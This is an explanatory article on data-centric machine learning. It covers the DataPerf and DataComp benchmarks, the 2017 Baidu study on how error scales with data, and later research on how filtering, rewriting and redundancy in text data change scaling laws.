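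Liu and Han also counted the time each method spent choosing data, which DataPerf's scores leave out. They compared the methods at 16 time budgets on two datasets, and at every budget the best method was either random sampling or training on all the data for fewer rounds. This is a serious objection to using selection to save computing time, but a weaker one to DataPerf's label-repair task, where the main saving is in human labour.

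Mazumder and colleagues planned to address the transfer problem with a "Closed Division". Contestants would submit an algorithm instead of a list of chosen examples, and the organisers would run it on a hidden training set. The label repair task already worked in a similar way, but the speech and image tasks did not. MLCommons does not seem to have built the division. In April 2026, its *DataPerf* repository still described only the 2023 challenges.

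### DataComp and DataComp-LM

Other researchers applied the same design to much larger models. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) offered contestants 12.8 billion captioned images from the web and fixed the code for training CLIP, a type of model from OpenAI that learns to match pictures with text. Contestants could filter this pool or bring their own data. The rules also fixed the total number of training examples, counting repeats. A team that kept half of the pool would train the model on that half twice, so a smaller dataset did not mean less training.

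The best dataset that Gadre and colleagues made had 1.4 billion pairs. A model trained on it recognised 79.2% of ImageNet pictures without any training on ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP scored 75.5% with the same model design and amount of computing, and a model trained on LAION-2B, a public dataset of 2.3 billion pairs, scored 73.1%. Filtering the pool raised accuracy by 6.9 points compared with using all of it.

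A single training run took from 4 to 40,000 hours of processor time, depending on the size of the contest, so Gadre and colleagues also checked whether small runs predict the results of large ones. The filters ranked in largely the same order across four sizes. That is encouraging for small benchmarks, though even the smallest of these runs trained a whole network, which DataPerf's tasks do not.

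DataComp-LM extended the approach to language models with 400 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Contestants filter a supplied pool of text or mix in other sources. A model is then trained on the resulting data using the organisers' fixed recipe and tested on 53 tasks.

### DataPerf since 2023

When MLCommons announced the 2023 winners, it said details of the 2024 challenges were "coming soon", but there is no sign that they took place. MLCommons instead merged DataPerf and Dynabench into a working group on data-centric machine-learning research. In July 2025, the group's page, *Data-centric ML*, listed meetings twice a month and plans for new challenges, but also the aim of finding a "sustainable funding model". By June 2026, MLCommons' front page no longer mentioned DataPerf.

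Dynabench has remained in use, though not for contests in choosing training data. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers use a modified version of the platform to label the language of web text. The researchers, some of them from MLCommons, produced a test set for 109 languages and found that existing tests overestimate how well software recognises many of them. This work fits the working group's plan to improve web data through human annotation.

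Similar contests now take place outside DataPerf. *OpenDataArena* (2025) ranks datasets for the later stages of language model training, using the same settings for each and drawing on more than 600 training runs. In another competition, teams chose data for a model that answers questions about pictures, and Oumi reported that the winning team raised accuracy from 38.8% to 46.1%.

In *DataSense-Bench* (2026), the contestants are AI agents that inspect the available data and submit ranked subsets for a fixed model before they see any training results. This rule would have prevented the trial and error that won DataPerf's data-buying challenge.

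### Diamos's part

Diamos is the seventh of the DataPerf paper's 45 authors, with Landing AI as his affiliation, but the paper does not describe his contribution. MLCommons does not list him among the creators of the four data challenges, though it credits Sudnya Diamos, another co-author, with helping on the image task. He was not one of the working group's chairs in 2025. Mazumder and colleagues attribute the Roman-numeral competition to Ng and two others. Diamos had earlier co-written the paper on MLPerf's training benchmark, so he had experience with this kind of project, but no published account connects him with a particular part of DataPerf.

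## How the argument connects to the 2017 scaling study

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), on which Diamos is the fourth of nine authors, reports that error fell along a smooth curve as he and his Baidu colleagues trained models on larger and larger shares of the same datasets. DataPerf, which came five years later, varies which examples a model learns from rather than how many. The 2017 result is the best evidence in Diamos's joint work that more data brings progress, but the study did not measure how better data changes the curve. Other researchers have since taken up that question.

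### What the study measured

The Baidu group studied machine translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character), image classification and speech recognition. For each task they took a leading type of model and a large dataset, shuffled the dataset and drew training sets from it, each about twice the size of the last. The largest was typically hundreds of times the size of the smallest. They scored all the models for a task on the same held-out examples. A small network can't make full use of a large dataset, so they also searched for the best network size for each training set. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-chip time.

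The data included 4.5 million pairs of German and English sentences, a billion-word text collection, ImageNet, and 11,940 hours of transcribed speech. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the image classifiers did little better than guessing. Beyond that point the error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut the error by the same percentage. The group expected every error curve to flatten eventually, but they saw this only on toy problems.

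### The formula

A learning curve of this kind has the form

error = a·m^b + c

where m is the amount of training data. The constant a sets the height of the curve. The power-law exponent b is negative and sets how steeply error falls. The constant c is the irreducible error, which remains however much data of the same kind engineers add.

Hestness and colleagues used c more narrowly, for the error left when a network of fixed size runs out of capacity. For example, their speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of speech, and the one with 6 million at around 860 hours. For their main results, they took the best network at each data size and left c out of the fit, because none of the resulting curves had flattened. The last two columns of the table follow from their exponents.

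| Task | Exponent b | Error removed by doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.31 | 19% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | −0.30 | 19% | 10 times |
| Machine translation | −0.13 | 8.5% | 225 times |
| Language modelling, characters | −0.09 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Language modelling, words | −0.07 | 4.5% | 36,000 times |

For speech, doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−0.30, or about 0.81. For language models, the "error" is the loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the actual next word, so a 4.5% lower loss does not mean 4.5% fewer wrong guesses. Existing theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would make the curves much steeper than the real ones. At −0.5, four times the data would halve the error.

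### What the study implied about data quality

Parts of the paper do point towards data-centric AI, because they suggest that a steeper curve would have to come from something other than new architectures. Better models lowered the curve but did not steepen it. Two quite different designs of word-level language model had almost the same exponent, and a better training algorithm cut the loss of character-level models by about 5% at every data size.

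The authors suspected that the steepness of the learning curve depended on the data. A steeper curve would require a model to learn more from each extra example, which they thought "might be difficult without adjustments to the data set". They suggested that future work plot learning curves for techniques such as data filtering and augmentation. They also expected wrong labels in the training or test data to add to the irreducible error. Irreducible error matters more as a system improves. If a recogniser gets 10% of characters wrong and 4 of those 10 points are irreducible, doubling the data removes 19% of the other 6 points, and the total falls by only 11%.

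These remarks take up a few sentences, and the group tested none of them on real tasks. The finding about architectures is also weaker support for data-centric AI than it looks. When loss falls slowly as data is added, a modest improvement in the model has the same effect as a large increase in data. At the exponent for word-level language models, an architecture that cuts the loss by 10% is equivalent to collecting five times as much text.

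Diamos later co-authored *Data Engineering for Everyone* and the People's Speech paper, but neither cites the 2017 study. In 2021, Janapa Reddi and colleagues described the field's greater problem as "too little data", which is closer to the scaling study than to Ng's advice about consistent labels.

### More data or better data

The study is an argument for collecting more data of the same kind, whereas data-centric AI is about improving the data. The two are compatible in principle, because better data could lower a, steepen b or reduce c. But they lead to different spending decisions, and Diamos's next paper on the subject considered only the quantity of data.

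Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, used the curves to estimate how much data the field would need to reach targets drawn from experts and earlier studies. Their estimates ranged from 33 times the existing data for speech to 971 times for character-level language models. (The error rates and exponent they list for speech give about 20 times, not 33.) Training a word-level model once through its 77 billion words would have taken 84 years on a single chip. They recommended chips with more memory and did not consider whether better-chosen data would reduce the amount needed.

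Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 200 times the 2019 target. Language models can learn from unlabelled web text because the text itself supplies the next word they are trained to predict. Speech recognisers such as Deep Speech need transcripts, so large datasets were harder to get and it was harder to ignore their quality.

### From 1,000 to 30,000 hours of speech

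The formula predicts about 64% less error with the roughly 30,000 hours of the People's Speech than with LibriSpeech's 1,000 hours, because 30^−0.30 is about 0.36.

That prediction holds only if the extra hours resemble the first thousand. The Baidu group drew random samples from one dataset and tested on speech from the same source. Recordings from elsewhere have their own learning curve, with different values of a, b and c, which can't be predicted from the audiobook curve. Galvez and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings are unlike audiobooks and that many of their transcripts contain mistakes. Either difference could keep the error on an audiobook test from falling as far as predicted. The prediction also goes well beyond the 11,940 hours that Baidu had.

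Parcollet and colleagues' comparison of two speech training sets allows a rough check. At Baidu's exponent, going from the smaller set to the noisier one, which is nearly twice as large, should cut the error by 18%. The actual reductions were smaller, at 15% on their own test, 12% on Common Voice, 7% on VoxPopuli and 5% on the harder LibriSpeech test. Label noise may not explain the whole shortfall, because Parcollet and colleagues kept the network the same size and counted wrong words, whereas Baidu enlarged its networks and counted wrong characters.

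### Diamos's account in 2024

In a March 2024 Nutanix podcast interview, *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers*, Diamos traced the study to an earlier speech project at Baidu. Jesse Engel, a materials scientist in the lab, had varied the system's settings one after another, and one of his plots suggested a simple relationship between accuracy, the amount of data and the size of the model. Diamos then took over a group of about 40 researchers and had them test whether the relationship was real. They spent about a year on the question and "absolutely could not break" the relationship.

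Diamos called the result "a repeatable recipe for intelligence" and said that systems would keep getting smarter as long as people could keep feeding them data and computation. He credited Dario Amodei, a former Baidu colleague who now runs Anthropic, with grasping what this meant and applying it to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Diamos dated the scaling study to 2016 instead of 2017. He may have been thinking of Deep Speech 2, which appeared in 2016 and already showed power-law gains for speech.

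The interview is the clearest statement of what Diamos himself took from the study, and he did not mention data quality in it. Data-centric AI is still relevant to his condition about feeding the system, because if suitable data run short, engineers have to get more out of what they have or use material they would once have thrown away. The word "intelligence" also overstates what the group measured, which was error on four specific tasks.

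### How filtering changes the curve

Newsha Ardalani, a co-author of the 2017 study and of DataPerf, later led the kind of experiment that the 2017 paper had proposed. For *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Ardalani, Feiyang Kang and colleagues made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered 14 of them in different ways and had a language model rewrite some or all of the text in the other nine. They then trained more than 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Kang, the second author, had shared first place in DataPerf's data-buying challenge.

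They fitted a formula with one term for the amount of data, one for the size of the model and a constant. The table shows how the data term changed as they added filters. Its coefficient corresponds to a in the 2017 formula, and its exponent corresponds to b without the minus sign.

| Filters applied | Data coefficient | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how predictable a language model finds the text) | 1,537 | 0.23 |
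| Also offensive content | 643 | 0.18 |
| Also garbled text | 442 | 0.17 |
| Also exact duplicates | 157 | 0.16 |

Changing the data did alter the exponent, as the Baidu group had suspected, but each filter made the curve shallower. Each filter also made the curve start lower, which mattered more in practice. A steeper curve helps only when there is enough data to make up for its higher start, and at a trillion tokens the data term is still about 2.7 with the first filter alone, compared with about 2 with all four.

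Rewriting all the text as questions and answers lowered the data exponent from 0.32 to 0.29, while mixing one part rewritten text with two parts original text raised it to 0.34. The mixture produced the kind of steeper curve the 2017 authors had hoped for, though the gain was small and the coefficient got worse.

Because the exponents differ, the curves cross, and the best dataset at one scale may not be the best at another. Hestness and colleagues had suggested comparing architectures on small datasets, since curves with the same slope keep their order as the data grow. Ardalani and colleagues found this method unreliable for comparing datasets and recommend fitting whole curves instead. Their own curves still require a long extrapolation, since training their largest model on their largest amount of data would take about 10^22 arithmetic operations, roughly 1/4,000 of what Llama 3.1 needed.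 The largest gains they report depend on such projections. For example, they estimate that removing exact duplicates left 83% of the data but made training about 100 times more efficient.

### The case against filtering

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied model training when computing power is plentiful but text is scarce. They made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, each keeping between 2% and 50% of the sample. They trained models of different sizes on each version, with many passes over the text, and looked for the lowest loss each version could produce on cleaner text.

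The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on text from any of the five filters. The researchers also added documents with the words in random order, which usually improved a large enough model. Their explanation is that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. They also suggest that a large network can handle junk in separate components, while in a small one the junk interferes with the useful material.

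For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, they project that unfiltered text would overtake one standard filtered version at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Below that point, they still expect filtering to matter. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

Their result also doesn't extend to wrong labels. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to get worse if it is trained often enough on text that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France, because that text looks reliable but is wrong. Bad transcripts harm a speech recogniser in the same way. Ng's mislabelled pills and the label errors in DataPerf are the same kind of error, so there is still a case for correcting them.

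The experiment is a bigger problem for contests that fix a small model. A contestant with a 15-million-parameter model would correctly conclude that filtering helps, but an engineer who applied the same filter to the training data for a much larger model, with enough computing power, would throw away useful text.

### Slowing returns

Under a power law, each extra hour or page already helps less than the one before. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, found that returns can shrink even faster. They trained more than 400 language models, with 20 million to 7 billion parameters, and identified two causes.

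One cause is redundancy. The researchers group similar documents to calculate a dataset's density, which is higher when it has many near-copies and little variety. Models trained on denser data gained less from additional text. The other cause is training a small model on too much text for its size, which companies often do because small models are cheaper to run. This causes the same flattening that Baidu saw in its small speech networks, so it reflects a limit of the model and isn't evidence against the data.

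Their adjusted formula predicted the loss of models trained on 500 billion tokens to within 0.16% on average, compared with 2.5% for the usual formula. The mathematical explanation is less convincing than the measurements. As written, their equation for redundant data makes performance fall with every added example, but they mean that it rises more slowly.

### Where the findings conflict

Ardalani's group and Mohri's reach opposite practical conclusions mainly because they studied different conditions. Ardalani and colleagues projected their curves as if engineers could always find more text of the same quality. Mohri and colleagues held the supply of text fixed, so every filter left less of it for training. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, expect heavily filtered datasets to run short as computing budgets grow, which would put more developers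 in the situation Mohri's group studied. When computing power is limited, repeating well-filtered text can still work better than using more text of lower quality.

The evidence conflicts on whether small experiments can identify the best dataset. In DataComp, filters for captioned images ranked in largely the same order at four scales, but the ranking of text datasets changed in the 2026 studies. The type of data or the filters may explain the difference, and nobody has run the same comparison on both types of data.

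The two groups also disagree about why learning curves bend. When Baidu's language models fell behind the power law, the researchers blamed poor training settings, and better settings usually closed much of the gap. Chen and colleagues found that poor settings hurt a model from the start but do not cause a later slowdown. They attributed the slowdown to redundant data and the balance between model and data. The Baidu group used older types of network and far less text, so each explanation could be right for the models that group studied.

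Duplicates are the least settled case. Ardalani and colleagues attribute the largest savings to removing them, and Chen and colleagues also found that redundancy slows progress. Mohri and colleagues removed duplicates from only one of their five filtered versions, and they removed other material from it too. They also acknowledge that their small samples probably contained far fewer duplicates than the full archive. Their results therefore can't show whether a very large model would do better with the duplicates left in.
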